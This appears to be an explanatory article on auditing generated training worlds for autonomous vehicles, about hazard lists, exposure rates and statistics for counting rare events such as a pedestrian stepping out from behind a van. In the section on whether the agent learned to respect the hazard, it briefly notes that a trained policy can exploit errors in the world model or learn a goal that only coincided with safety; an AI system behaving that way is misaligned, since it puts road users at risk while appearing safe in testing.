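# Auditing generated training worlds for missing hazards and rare human behaviour

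## What generated training worlds are and what an audit asks

A generative world model is a machine-learning model that produces future observations, usually video, from a starting scene and an agent's actions. For example, given a few frames of a street seen through a windscreen and the action of holding the car's speed, it generates the next fraction of a second of video. It can then use that output and a new action to generate what follows. An agent that gets its observations this way operates in a generated world. Developers of robots and self-driving cars increasingly train and test their machines in such worlds because real practice is slow and expensive, and nobody can stage the worst situations on a public road without putting people at risk.

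The models that generate training worlds learn from recordings, which contain few accidents and little unusual human behaviour. A generated world can look convincing for hours and still lack the events that injure people, or show them ending harmlessly. Auditing such a world means finding out which dangers it omits or understates, preferably before a machine trained there encounters them in the real world.

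A car is driving along a residential street at 40 km/h when a pedestrian walks into its lane from behind a van parked at the kerb. Driving instructors warn about this, but most hours of recorded driving contain no instance of it.

### From past frames to one possible future

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from an old diagram in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and reward. An agent's action changes the state of the world, and the agent then observes part of that state. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes the change as wₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | wₜ, aₜ), where the next state is a random draw that depends on the present state and the action, and treats each video frame as a lossy view of the state at that moment. A video world model never receives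 the state, and must use past frames and an action to produce a probability distribution over future frames.

The van shows why a distribution is needed. Someone may be standing behind it, and the frames so far don't show whether anyone is. A correct model would give most of its probability to futures in which nothing happens and a little to futures in which a person appears. The right amount depends on how often this happens on real streets, and a model that gives those futures no probability is wrong.

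Many current systems use a method called diffusion to draw a future from the distribution. In one common version, the developer blends a real clip x with random noise ε to get (1 − t)x + tε, for some t between 0 and 1, and trains a network to estimate ε − x, the direction from the clip towards the noise. To generate a clip, the program starts with noise alone (t = 1) and follows the estimated direction backwards until a clean clip remains. At every step, the network also receives the past frames, the action and any text prompt, which steer the result. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the chipmaker's technical report on a driving world model, describes this kind of training, followed by a compression stage that cuts generation to two steps.

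The frames and the action narrow down the possible futures, and the noise picks one. With one draw the road stays empty; with another, a foot appears past the van's bumper. So an auditor can replay the same scene with fresh noise and count what happens, or store the noise and change only the car's action, or hunt for the draws that end badly. (Some samplers add more noise between steps, and anyone who wants to repeat a run has to store that too.)

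That compression stage may lose rare events. It minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages a penalty over the clips that the model itself generates, so a clip it never generates doesn't enter the average. Suppose an event makes up a share δ of the real data, and the model drops it entirely while getting everything else right. The penalty is then −ln(1 − δ), or about 0.0001 for an event in one clip out of ten thousand. In theory, then, this objective barely penalises a model for dropping a rare event. Whether OmniDreams lost any this way is unknown, because NVIDIA compared its training stages on video quality, vehicles and lanes, and none of those scores would reveal such a loss.

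### Two older ways to build a test world

In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, artists and programmers make the streets and the things in them. If no rule makes a pedestrian step out from behind a van, it doesn't happen, and anyone can find that omission by reading the scenario code.

Reconstruction software turns footage from a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene, often made of small coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, and renders it from new viewpoints. The images are accurate near the original route, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes blurring, ghosting and missing pieces further away. The scene contains only what the cameras recorded, and although developers can move the recorded road users around, they struggle to add anything else.

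A generative model escapes both limits, but it has no scenario file to read or source recording to replay, so there is no inventory of what it can produce. That information is spread across its learned parameters, two billion of them in OmniDreams, and in practice an auditor has to run the model to find out. Looking at the output is not enough. World Labs distinguishes renderers, which output pixels and aim for visual plausibility, from simulators, which output a state that obeys geometry and physics, and warns that a renderer's output, however beautiful, is no basis for training a robot. The distinction is sound, although World Labs sells products in this field and has an interest in drawing it.

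### Training, testing and choosing actions

Developers put world models to three uses, and a missing hazard does different damage in each.

Training is the most ambitious use of a generated world. An agent practises in the world, and the rewards it collects shape its policy, the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. If nobody ever steps out from behind a van, the policy gets no training in slowing down there. The agent may even learn not to slow down, because slowing takes time and, where the reward includes progress, passing vans at full speed scores better.

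In testing, the developer holds the policy fixed and counts its failures over many rollouts (runs of an agent inside the world). A missing hazard doesn't change the policy at this stage, but it makes the measurement unreliable. On a street where no pedestrian steps out, a reckless policy and a careful one get the same score. Similarly, in robot manipulation, two of the world models in *GroundedDream* (2026) overstated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look alike. Even a correct success rate can mislead a developer about what to fix, since models in *WorldFailBench* (2026) with well-correlated success rates could still misrepresent which failures occurred.

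The third use is at run time, when the car's computer generates a future for each of several candidate actions and takes the action with the best outcome. If the model never generates the pedestrian, braking and carrying on both appear safe, and the computer favours carrying on because it is quicker. No test engineer can catch this error before it affects the car's driving. Better prediction may help. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that a model trained partly on accident videos chose the better path more reliably than the baseline on hard driving scenes. But *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), which studied robot arms, improved its models' predictions of failure and found no statistically established benefit when those models picked among candidate actions.

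Evidence that a world model suits one use therefore does not show that it suits another. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) bases the tests on the model's declared use. If the model is meant for testing policies, evaluators run fixed policies both in the model and in reality and compare the results. If it is meant for training, they let an optimiser improve a policy inside the model on a fixed budget, then measure that policy's successes and safety violations in reality or in an already trusted simulator.

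### What three developers have shown and measured

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and produces lidar (laser range) data as well as camera images. Engineers control it with driving actions, the layout of roads and road users, and text. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving data is limited by what that fleet has encountered, whereas Genie 3 learned from an enormous variety of videos and can generate things no Waymo car has met. The announcement shows a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, but its gallery of rare events includes only one pedestrian, a person in a T-rex costume.

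These demonstrations show that the model produced such a scene on request at least once. Waymo gave no figures for how often requests succeed, how often dangers appear without being requested, or how closely their outcomes match real ones. *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's page for the underlying model, Genie 3, promotes it for training autonomous vehicles but also calls accurate interaction between several independent agents an ongoing research challenge. That challenge includes a driver and a pedestrian reacting to each other. Waymo's further training may have improved such interactions, but the announcement includes no measurement of them.

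NVIDIA published far more about OmniDreams in June 2026, including code and model weights. The system runs in a closed loop, meaning the agent's actions change what it observes next. A driving policy sends its planned path to a program called AlpaSim, which tracks where everything is and sketches it, with lanes as lines and road users as boxes. OmniDreams turns the sketch into camera images, guided by its own recent frames and a text prompt about weather and light. The policy then plans again from these images.

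In the standard version, whether anyone walks out from behind the van depends on the boxes and their paths, which come from outside the video model, for instance from a recorded drive. The model supplies the person's appearance and limb movements. An auditor can therefore check whether the source of the boxes ever includes a pedestrian stepping out, and whether the video model renders that pedestrian well. NVIDIA also trained a variant that animates objects without boxes, deleting moving boxes at random during training.

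The four-camera version generates 16 frames at once, about 533 milliseconds of video, and the car's path is fixed for that long. At 40 km/h, the car travels almost six metres before it can respond to a pedestrian who appears early in the batch.

NVIDIA advertises rare and safety-critical situations "with a single prompt". Its evidence is pictures and videos of snow, a mattress on a car roof, and odd objects inserted into a street. Its staff searched for under-represented conditions and gave them extra weight in the later part of some 21,500 hours of training video. They also set aside 5,000 test clips balanced across categories that include pedestrians, pushchairs and accident scenes. But the published scores are averages over 1,000 of those clips, and they cover video realism, vehicle detection and lane detection, with no separate score for pedestrians. The realism score, Fréchet video distance,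 compares the overall statistics of generated and real footage, so a generator could leave out one clip in ten thousand and hardly change the score.

In its most ambitious measurement, NVIDIA ran four driving policies through 501 scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, its own reconstruction-based simulator. The policies ranked in the same order both times. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls this direct evidence of a faithful proxy for the real world, which is too strong, because the comparison is with another simulator and three of the four policies are a single network with four, two or one cameras. Incidents also counted only while the car was within four metres of the recorded car's path, where NuRec is reliable and where, in most recordings, nothing went wrong. The result is decent evidence about ordinary driving, but there is very little in it about the pedestrian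 and the van.

Genie 4, the newest of the three, is a general-purpose model that Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced on 27 October in *Genie 4*. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, explains that users change a scene by typing while it runs, and that a Gemini language model breaks complicated requests into steps and oversees them. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, two Genie researchers named robotics and the simulation of disasters as main applications, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, promises "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". The same page lists several limits: around a minute of continuous interaction, imperfect copies of real places, unsolved interaction between agents, and object permanence that can drift. Object permanence matters for the van because a person who walks behind it has to go on existing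 while out of sight. The page offers no rare-event figures, and Yasar (2026), in *Google Genie 4 brings world models closer to robot and AI testing*, judges that accuracy gaps limit how far companies can rehearse robots in it today.

### Four questions about one pedestrian

*Does the hazard appear unprompted?* An auditor can start many rollouts on streets with parked vans, without prompting for a pedestrian, and count how often somebody steps out. The count means little without a real-world rate to compare it with. Too many pedestrians stepping out also distort a driving policy, which may learn to crawl past every parked vehicle.

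*Does it appear on request?* The auditor now asks for the pedestrian by writing a text prompt, drawing a box with a path, or editing the first frame. Waymo's tornado and NVIDIA's mattress were generated on request, so they don't show how often such hazards appear unprompted. A model that produces hazards only on request can still be useful, but a person has to think of each one and decide how often it should occur, so any hazard nobody thinks of will be missing.

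*Does it end as it would in reality?* Suppose the pedestrian appears four metres ahead of a car at 40 km/h. The car covers that distance in 0.36 seconds, too quickly for any brakes to stop it. If the generated pedestrian skips back or fades, or the car somehow halts, the world contains the hazard but a system trained in it learns that the hazard is harmless. Two biases make these false endings more likely. Survivorship bias is the skew that arises because dangerous moments in the training recordings almost always ended safely. Optimism bias is a world model's tendency to predict success or safety where the real outcome is failure or harm. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, gives a clear example of optimism bias. The instruction specified that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift with no visual flaw, so an inspector looking for glitches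 would have passed it.

*Did the agent learn to respect the hazard?* A world can include pedestrians at the right rate and model their injuries correctly, yet the policy may still be wrong because it exploited an error in the model or learned a goal that only coincided with safety during training. The auditor has to examine how the policy behaves, ideally somewhere other than the world that trained it, and check, for example, whether the car slows beside the van before anyone is visible.

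Waymo's record shows how different these questions can be. Its February gallery included a generated flooded street, but that was not evidence that its cars had learned to avoid floods. In May it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water, and in late June it recalled 3,871 because some could enter closed construction zones on fast roads and keep going. A Chinese trade column, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), recounts both recalls and warns against treating them simply as faults of the world model. That warning is fair, because a car can enter a closed lane after missing the sign or after detecting it and ranking another risk higher.

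## Listing the hazards and behaviours that should appear

A viewer is unlikely to notice that generated video lacks a closed motorway lane unless they expected to see one. An auditor therefore lists what should appear before looking at the model's output. The list has to come from a source independent of the model and its training data. If the auditor compiles it from rollouts or from labels on the training videos, any hazard missing there will also be missing from the list, and the auditor won't detect the omission.

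### Where the machine may go

The list starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a developer intends a system to work. Suppose a robotaxi company allows its cars on city streets and freeways in one county, day and night, in any weather except snow. The list then needs school buses and night-time roadworks, but can leave out snowploughs. The standard ISO 34503, first published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD.

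The list should also cover hazards at the edges of the domain. A company can exclude flooded roads, but a car already out when the rain starts may still encounter one, so flooding stays on the list with a lower expected frequency.

### Six layers of a street

Driving researchers describe a scene in layers so they can go through a domain methodically. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) uses five layers: the road, the structures around it, temporary changes to either, moving objects, and environmental conditions such as weather. The paper adapts a six-layer scheme but omits the layer for digital information, such as radio messages between vehicles, because a camera can't capture it.

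In the example of the pedestrian and the van, the first layer holds a two-lane residential street and the second holds its houses and hedges. The van belongs with the pedestrian among the moving objects because it could drive off. The auditor then changes one layer at a time. A skip on the pavement (a temporary change) forces people to walk in the road, and low sun hides them from the camera. Six layers of ten entries each give a million full combinations but only 1,500 pairs, so it is practical to go through the pairs and keep those where someone can explain why the two entries are worse together.

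Each entry also needs numerical ranges. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers most often sort scenarios into functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical one adds ranges, and a concrete one fixes every value. For example, "A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" is functional. Adding "3 to 40 metres ahead of a car doing 20 to 50 km/h" makes it logical, which is the right level for a reference list. Without the ranges, a model that only generated pedestrians at a comfortable 40 metres would satisfy the entry.

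### Triggering conditions and the ISO standards

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is an international standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A car's camera and software can work as designed, yet the car can still do something hazardous because its specification or performance falls short. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes the shortfall, such as low sun behind a road sign preventing the car from reading it. The standard treats conditions that disrupt planning algorithms separately from those that disrupt sensors and actuators, and calls for an analysis of foreseeable misuse.

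Triggering conditions depend on the car. Low sun may blind a camera and leave a lidar unaffected, so a list built only from one car's known weaknesses will not suit the next car. It is safer to list hazards that any road user could meet and attach known triggering conditions to them. In the master's thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) judged that no mature method existed for finding triggering conditions and proposed a structured vocabulary linking scenarios, shortfalls and hazardous manoeuvres.

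The scenario standards help with sorting, but they leave large gaps. ISO 34502, which ISO (2022) published for scenario-based safety evaluation, applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse and cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover the pedestrian and the van or any delivery robot on a pavement. ISO 34504, first published in 2024, covers the categorisation of scenarios, and in June 2025 ISO (2025) added ISO 34505 on evaluating scenarios and extending them into test cases. ISO 21448 excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", so an auditor who relied on these standards alone would find little about vandals or pranksters. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but ISO began a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026, so an audit should record which edition it used.

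### Two familiar hazards at Waymo

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator on 6 May, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026), and nobody was hurt. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather, but NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that there was still no permanent remedy.

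The construction-zone recall covered two kinds of failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June, Waymo updated the software to improve recognition, change the priorities and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone.

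Floods and roadworks are familiar hazards, and DoNews assumes that both were in the systems Waymo trained on. Neither recall report mentions simulation or a world model, but both show how much detail an entry needs. A row of cones on an empty road at noon would meet an entry that reads only "roadworks". To match the Bay Area explanation, the entry should specify that cones close a lane while another hazard pushes the car towards the closed lane. In the flood, the car detected the water but then made the wrong decision, so a useful entry specifies a fast road and water too deep to cross.

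Incidents involving closed lanes resumed after the June update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing repeated incursions despite corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. An auditor should therefore have kept closed lanes on the list after the June update, and should keep them there during the freeway suspension because Waymo intends to return.

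### What each source leaves out

*Crash databases* are the natural first source because they record the worst outcomes. But they leave out everything that ended without a crash, including all eleven of Waymo's autumn incursions. They also give little detail about the seconds before impact, and police forms designed for motor vehicles contain little about pavement robots.

*Near-miss records* fill part of that gap. Researchers put cameras in volunteers' cars and usually use software to find near misses by detecting hard braking or swerving. The software can't detect a near miss this way if the driver passes half a metre from a child without noticing, because the driver doesn't brake or swerve.

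A *fleet's own logs* include the miles in which nothing happened, so they are the best source for how often hazards and behaviours occur. However, engineers often search them by what the car recognised at the time. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so a search for recognised closure signs would have missed all six events. Logs also reflect past restrictions on the fleet. Waymo has kept its cars away from likely floods since April, so its logs from that period will make floods look rarer than they are.

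*Incident reports* vary a lot in detail. *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a reposted record of a Waymo freeway collision, has coded fields for the weather, the road type, the car's movement and whether the car was within its ODD. It also carries a warning that the company submitted the report and that involvement does not establish fault. Federal accident investigations are much more detailed, but there are few of them. In its account of a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the NTSB notes that the child was crossing mid-block and that five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A hazard list should include the queue because stopped cars can hide a child.

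Recall notices can reveal failures that hurt nobody. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing. Few people would think to list the second part of that behaviour. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds a case in which a car was following a police officer's directions, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. But recalls cover only what a company or regulator treats as a defect, and they are slow. NHTSA's first published version of the construction-zone report is dated 17 June, 67 days after the first Phoenix event.

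*Brainstorming* is the only one of these sources that can supply a hazard nobody has recorded. Experts tend to imagine variations on what they have seen, but language models can widen the search. Hubert and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe real street scenes layer by layer, then turn each scene into an edge case by editing a single layer. They scored the results by similarity to the nearest real scene, which measures novelty but not likelihood or danger. One version of the score only counts objects by type, so it treats a pedestrian waiting at the kerb the same as one stepping into the road.

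A language model and a video generator may also share the same gaps, because both may have learned from much of the same internet material. Gemini would be a particularly poor choice for writing the list in an audit of Genie 4, because a Gemini model already interprets users' requests in that system. Suggestions from a language model are useful additions to a list that people have built from records.

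### Attaching a rate and a severity

An exposure rate is a count divided by the amount of driving in which the event could have happened. Suppose reviewers watch 500 hours of dashcam video from residential streets and see somebody step out from behind a parked vehicle four times. That is 8 per 1,000 hours, but with so few events the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20. If they had seen none, they could say only that the rate is probably below 6 per 1,000 hours. (With no events in *n* hours, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.)

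Crash records need another step, because they count only the exposures that ended badly:

crash rate = exposure rate × share of exposures that end in a crash.

If crashes with people who step into the road happen once every 10 million miles, and one step-out in a thousand ends in a crash, then people step out about once every 10,000 miles. The one-in-a-thousand figure is the weakest part of this estimate because it is often a guess.

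Waymo's June recall lists thirteen entries into construction zones, but they fell on only three dates. Cars running the same software past the same closure are likely to repeat the same mistake, so treating the thirteen as independent would make the rate look better established than it is. The thirteen are also all failures, so they don't give an exposure rate. To calculate one, an auditor would need the number of closures the fleet encountered, including those it handled correctly, and the freeway miles it drove, but Waymo's filing gives neither.

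A hazard's rate should be calculated over the conditions in which it tends to occur. Floods per mile driven in a year will be a tiny number because most miles are dry, so a generated rainstorm should be compared with the much higher rate on fast roads in heavy rain.

An auditor can grade severity on the scale in ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, which runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). The grade should reflect the worst credible outcome with people present. The San Antonio car was empty and nobody was hurt, but the same flood could have killed a family inside it. Rate and severity are best kept in separate columns, because multiplying them to rank hazards hides that one of the two numbers may be wrong by a factor of ten.

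### A sample list for a robotaxi

The severity grades below are illustrative, and the fourth column shows where an operator could get a rate for its own city.

| Scenario class | Main layer | Source of the entry | Exposure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 3–40 m ahead | Moving actors | Crash databases | Per hour on streets with parked vehicles, from dashcam video | S3 |
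| Child crosses mid-block near a school, beside queuing cars | Moving actors | NTSB | Per trip past a school at opening or closing time, from fleet logs | S3 |
| School bus keeps its lights flashing after the car has stopped and waited | Moving actors | NHTSA | Per stopped bus, from fleet logs | S3 |
| Cones close a freeway lane while another hazard pushes the car towards it | Temporary changes | NHTSA | Per closure passed, from road agencies' schedules and fleet video | S3 |
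| Water too deep to cross on a fast road | Weather | NHTSA | Per mile in heavy rain, from flood and traffic records | S3 |
| Officer directing traffic disappears behind a vehicle | Moving actors | Claims Journal | Per junction under manual control, from police records and fleet video | S2 |
| Bystander crouches beside a wheel as the car is about to pull away | Moving actors | Expert brainstorming | Per pick-up or drop-off, from kerbside video | S3 |
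| Someone deliberately blocks the car, or puts a traffic cone on its bonnet | Moving actors | Expert brainstorming | Per hour in the city centre, by time of day, from the operator's incident log | S2 |
| Power cut darkens the traffic lights and cuts off remote assistance | Communications | Language model, then expert review | Per year, from the utility's outage records | S3 |
| Anything that fits no other row | Any | Unfiltered real footage | Per 100 hours watched | Case by case |

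Seven of the ten rows have the top grade, which is typical because a car can kill somebody in most situations worth listing. An auditor therefore chooses which rows to examine first mainly by their exposure rates. The row on deliberate interference is the hardest to keep up to date, because people change their methods once they learn what stops the car.

### Events that fit no row

No list of hazards and behaviours is complete. DoNews argues that nobody can list everything that happens on real roads, and that situations covered in training can still cause a new failure when combined with a particular speed, traffic flow or temporary sign.

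In November, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Highway 280 when a Waymo tried to pass them, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. The sample list has a row for cones and a row for an officer directing traffic, but neither covers a road closure made by moving police cars without cones.

The last row is for such events. Reviewers watch randomly chosen stretches of real footage, without any software filter, and write a sentence about anything that would make a careful driver change course or speed but matches no row. When similar sentences accumulate, the auditor adds a row for them. The share of events in this open class also roughly measures how much the list is missing.

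Human review produces only a partial list. Reviewers overlook things that seem normal to them, and a hazard that occurs once in a million hours will probably not turn up in a few hundred.

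## Counting how often hazards appear unprompted

Once an auditor has a list of hazards with a rate for each, they can count how often each hazard appears unprompted in the generated world. An agent practising in that world would meet the hazard that often.

### From starting scenes to a rate

Suppose the hazard is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The auditor first collects starting scenes the way the developer's training program does, with the same mix of streets, weather and text prompts rather than showcase scenes, and has the agent in training drive. In a system like OmniDreams, the boxes for other road users must also come from the source that training uses, so the count mostly measures that source.

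The auditor then generates a fixed number of clips with fresh noise, preferably each from a different scene. Clips from the same scene tend to resemble each other, because if a van has a solid hedge behind it, people will rarely emerge from there in any of the clips. If clips from the same scene have a correlation of 0.1, then 20,000 clips from 400 scenes carry about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. This effective sample size is the number of clips divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per scene and ρ is their correlation. Generating 20,000 clips is practical. The model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* takes about 23 seconds on one graphics processor to generate 25 frames, so 20,000 such clips take 128 hours.

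Before anyone watches the clips, the auditor writes a rule for what counts as the hazard on the list, including whether the person has to enter the car's lane. If the person is already visible in the starting frames, the auditor records the clip in a separate column, because the person came from the recording and the model only continued their movement.

Finally, the auditor compares the count with the exposure rate, in the same unit. The rate in the earlier dashcam example, eight step-outs per 1,000 hours, is one in 45,000 ten-second clips, so a perfect model would probably produce none in 20,000 clips. The auditor can get a more useful number by starting every clip as the car approaches a parked van and measuring the real rate over the same kind of moment. Suppose this real rate is 1 in 2,000.

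The method is older than driving world models. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a program to label every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, then compared how much area each kind of object filled. The generated images of churches and bedrooms contained too few people. The missing people were left out rather than drawn badly, and the pictures still looked good. Bau and colleagues also compared two random sets of real images to see how large a difference chance alone could produce, and an auditor should do the same.

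### Labelling clips by machine

Watching 20,000 clips for every hazard on a list is impractical. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *SCOUT* that a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label one driving scene. At that rate, labelling 20,000 scenes would take more than 3,300 hours. Their alternative, developed at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, detects which of 68 kinds of traffic conflict appear in a scene of 5 to 15 seconds. The kinds come from SHRP2, a large study of human drivers in instrumented cars.

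Experts designed a mostly automatic program that labelled 10,000 scenes from a real fleet. The researchers used most of these labels to fine-tune a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text), which labelled 80,000 more scenes. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce the labels from data that the car's perception software already computes. On average across four groups of conflicts, SCOUT found 79% of those present, and 82% of its detections were right. The vision-language model scored 82% and 86% on the same measures, but took 69.4 seconds per scene, compared with 7.3 for SCOUT.

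That is good enough for sorting a fleet's recordings, but there are several obstacles to using it for an audit. Yildiz and colleagues used only real footage, so SCOUT's accuracy on generated video is unknown. The 68 kinds describe vehicles in conflict with other vehicles, which leaves out the pedestrian and the van. The pipeline also cut scenes out of longer recordings because something interesting happened in them, so a conflict's share of the scenes is not an exposure rate.

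Two of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The vision-language model's labels matched the reference completely in 76.2% of scenes, but only 84.5% of individual labels matched. Taken literally, these figures imply that the model got about a third of the labels right in the remaining scenes, fewer than if it had answered "no" every time. Perhaps the second figure covers only some of the labels.

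Rarity is the biggest obstacle to counting hazards. If a labeller has SCOUT's average scores on a conflict present in 10% of scenes, it must be raising a false alarm on about 2% of the other scenes. That does little harm at that frequency, but if only 10 clips in 20,000 contain the hazard, the same false-alarm rate produces nearly 400 false flags. An auditor therefore needs to know the detector's sensitivity (the share of clips with the hazard that it flags) and specificity (the share of clips without the hazard that it does not flag) for each class. Yildiz and colleagues did not publish specificity.

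### Twenty-four flags

Now suppose the auditor has a much better detector, with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. At the real rate of 1 in 2,000, ten of the 20,000 generated clips should show a step-out. The detector flags 24 clips.

At first sight the world has more than twice as many step-outs as it should. But 0.1% of nearly 20,000 clips is 20 false flags, which leaves about four real ones, and the detector misses a fifth of the real ones. The general correction is

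real cases = (flags − (1 − specificity) × clips) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which here gives (24 − 20) ÷ 0.799, or about 5. So the world seems to have half as many step-outs as it should.

That conclusion is also premature, because very different worlds produce similar numbers of flags:

| Clips that really show a step-out | Real cases flagged | False flags | Total flags, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
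| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 28 |

Chance alone moves the total by about five in either direction. A world with no step-outs would give 24 or more flags about one time in five, and a world with the right number would give 24 or fewer about one time in four. The 95% interval for the corrected count runs from zero to about 20.

The interval also assumes that the specificity is exactly 99.9%. If it were 99.88%, false alarms alone would be expected to produce all 24 flags, and the corrected count would be zero. If it were 99.95%, the corrected count would be 17 or 18. The auditor would need about 400,000 clips known to be free of the hazard to estimate the specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

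Having people review the 24 flags takes far less work. If they confirm four, the model can evidently produce the hazard. The estimate stays at 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, but the interval narrows to between 1 and 13. That range still includes the expected 10, so the auditor needs more clips. If 80,000 clips gave 16 confirmed cases, the interval would run from 11 to 32. That is below the expected 40, so the auditor could conclude that step-outs are too rare in this world.

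Reviewing the flagged clips removes false alarms but doesn't find the hazards the detector missed. In the example, the detector probably missed one step-out among the 19,976 unflagged clips, and spot checks would almost never find it. So the auditor has to measure the detector's sensitivity on clips known to contain the hazard, some real and some generated on request. If the detector catches 80 out of 100 such clips, that puts its sensitivity between 71% and 87%.

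### When the count is zero

If a hazard has probability p in each clip, the chance of seeing none in n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This 95% upper limit is the rule of three, which the dashcam example also used.

With 20,000 clips, the upper limit on the step-out rate is about 1 in 6,700, so a confirmed count of zero would show that the model generates step-outs less often than the real rate of 1 in 2,000. About 6,000 clips would be enough to show this, or 7,500 with a detector that catches 80% of cases. But if the 20,000 clips came from only 400 scenes and were equivalent to 3,400 independent clips, the limit would be about 1 in 1,100, and a count of zero would be compatible with a model that generates step-outs at the real rate.

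The 3/n rule applies to one hazard, chosen in advance. If 40 items on the list never appear and the auditor wants 95% confidence that all 40 limits hold at once, a simple correction raises each limit from 3/n to 6.7/n. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), a statistics paper, notes that the interval estimates then available covered only the total probability of everything unseen, not the probability of each unseen event.

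That total is called the missing mass, the combined probability of the classes that a source can produce but has not yet shown in the sample. It is usually estimated with the Good–Turing method, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Reviewers sort every clip into a class, adding new classes as needed, then divide the number of classes that occur exactly once by n.

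The estimate works because the next new clip is in nearly the same position as a clip removed at random from the sample. The removed clip is the only member of its class with probability (classes seen once) ÷ n, and in that case no remaining clip shows its class. So if 14 classes appear once each in 20,000 clips, the missing mass is about 0.07%, and roughly one of the next 1,400 clips should belong to an unseen class.

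The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the classes. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split 14 activities recorded by wearable motion sensors into 78 states, based on the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and more of the probability fell into states with few examples. They also count classes that appear fewer than a chosen number of times, such as five. This threshold suits a training world, where an agent is unlikely to learn much from a single pedestrian. The estimate can also be imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error at about 0.61/n, so with 20,000 clips the typical error could reach 0.55 percentage points, eight times the estimate in the example.

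More importantly, Good–Turing estimates only how much of the generator's own output remains unseen, so it cannot reveal hazards that the generator never produces. If a model generates empty streets, parked cars and cyclists thousands of times each but never a pedestrian, no class occurs exactly once, and the estimated missing mass is zero despite the serious defect. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that search for new knowledge. It treats the estimate as a check on repetition in one batch from the current generator, not as a measure of the valid discoveries still to be made. Artifacts also distort the estimate, since a car that melts into a hedge in one sample counts as a class seen once.

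The auditor needs real clips to estimate how much of reality the generated sample is missing. If 30 out of 10,000 fresh real clips belong to classes that never occur in the generated sample, those classes make up about 0.3% of real driving. Some of them might still turn up in a larger generated sample.

### Measuring coverage

Counting one hazard at a time doesn't show how much of the operational design domain the clips cover. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage. Type I concerns whether the scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the design domain, and Type II concerns whether they cover everything relevant in the driving data.

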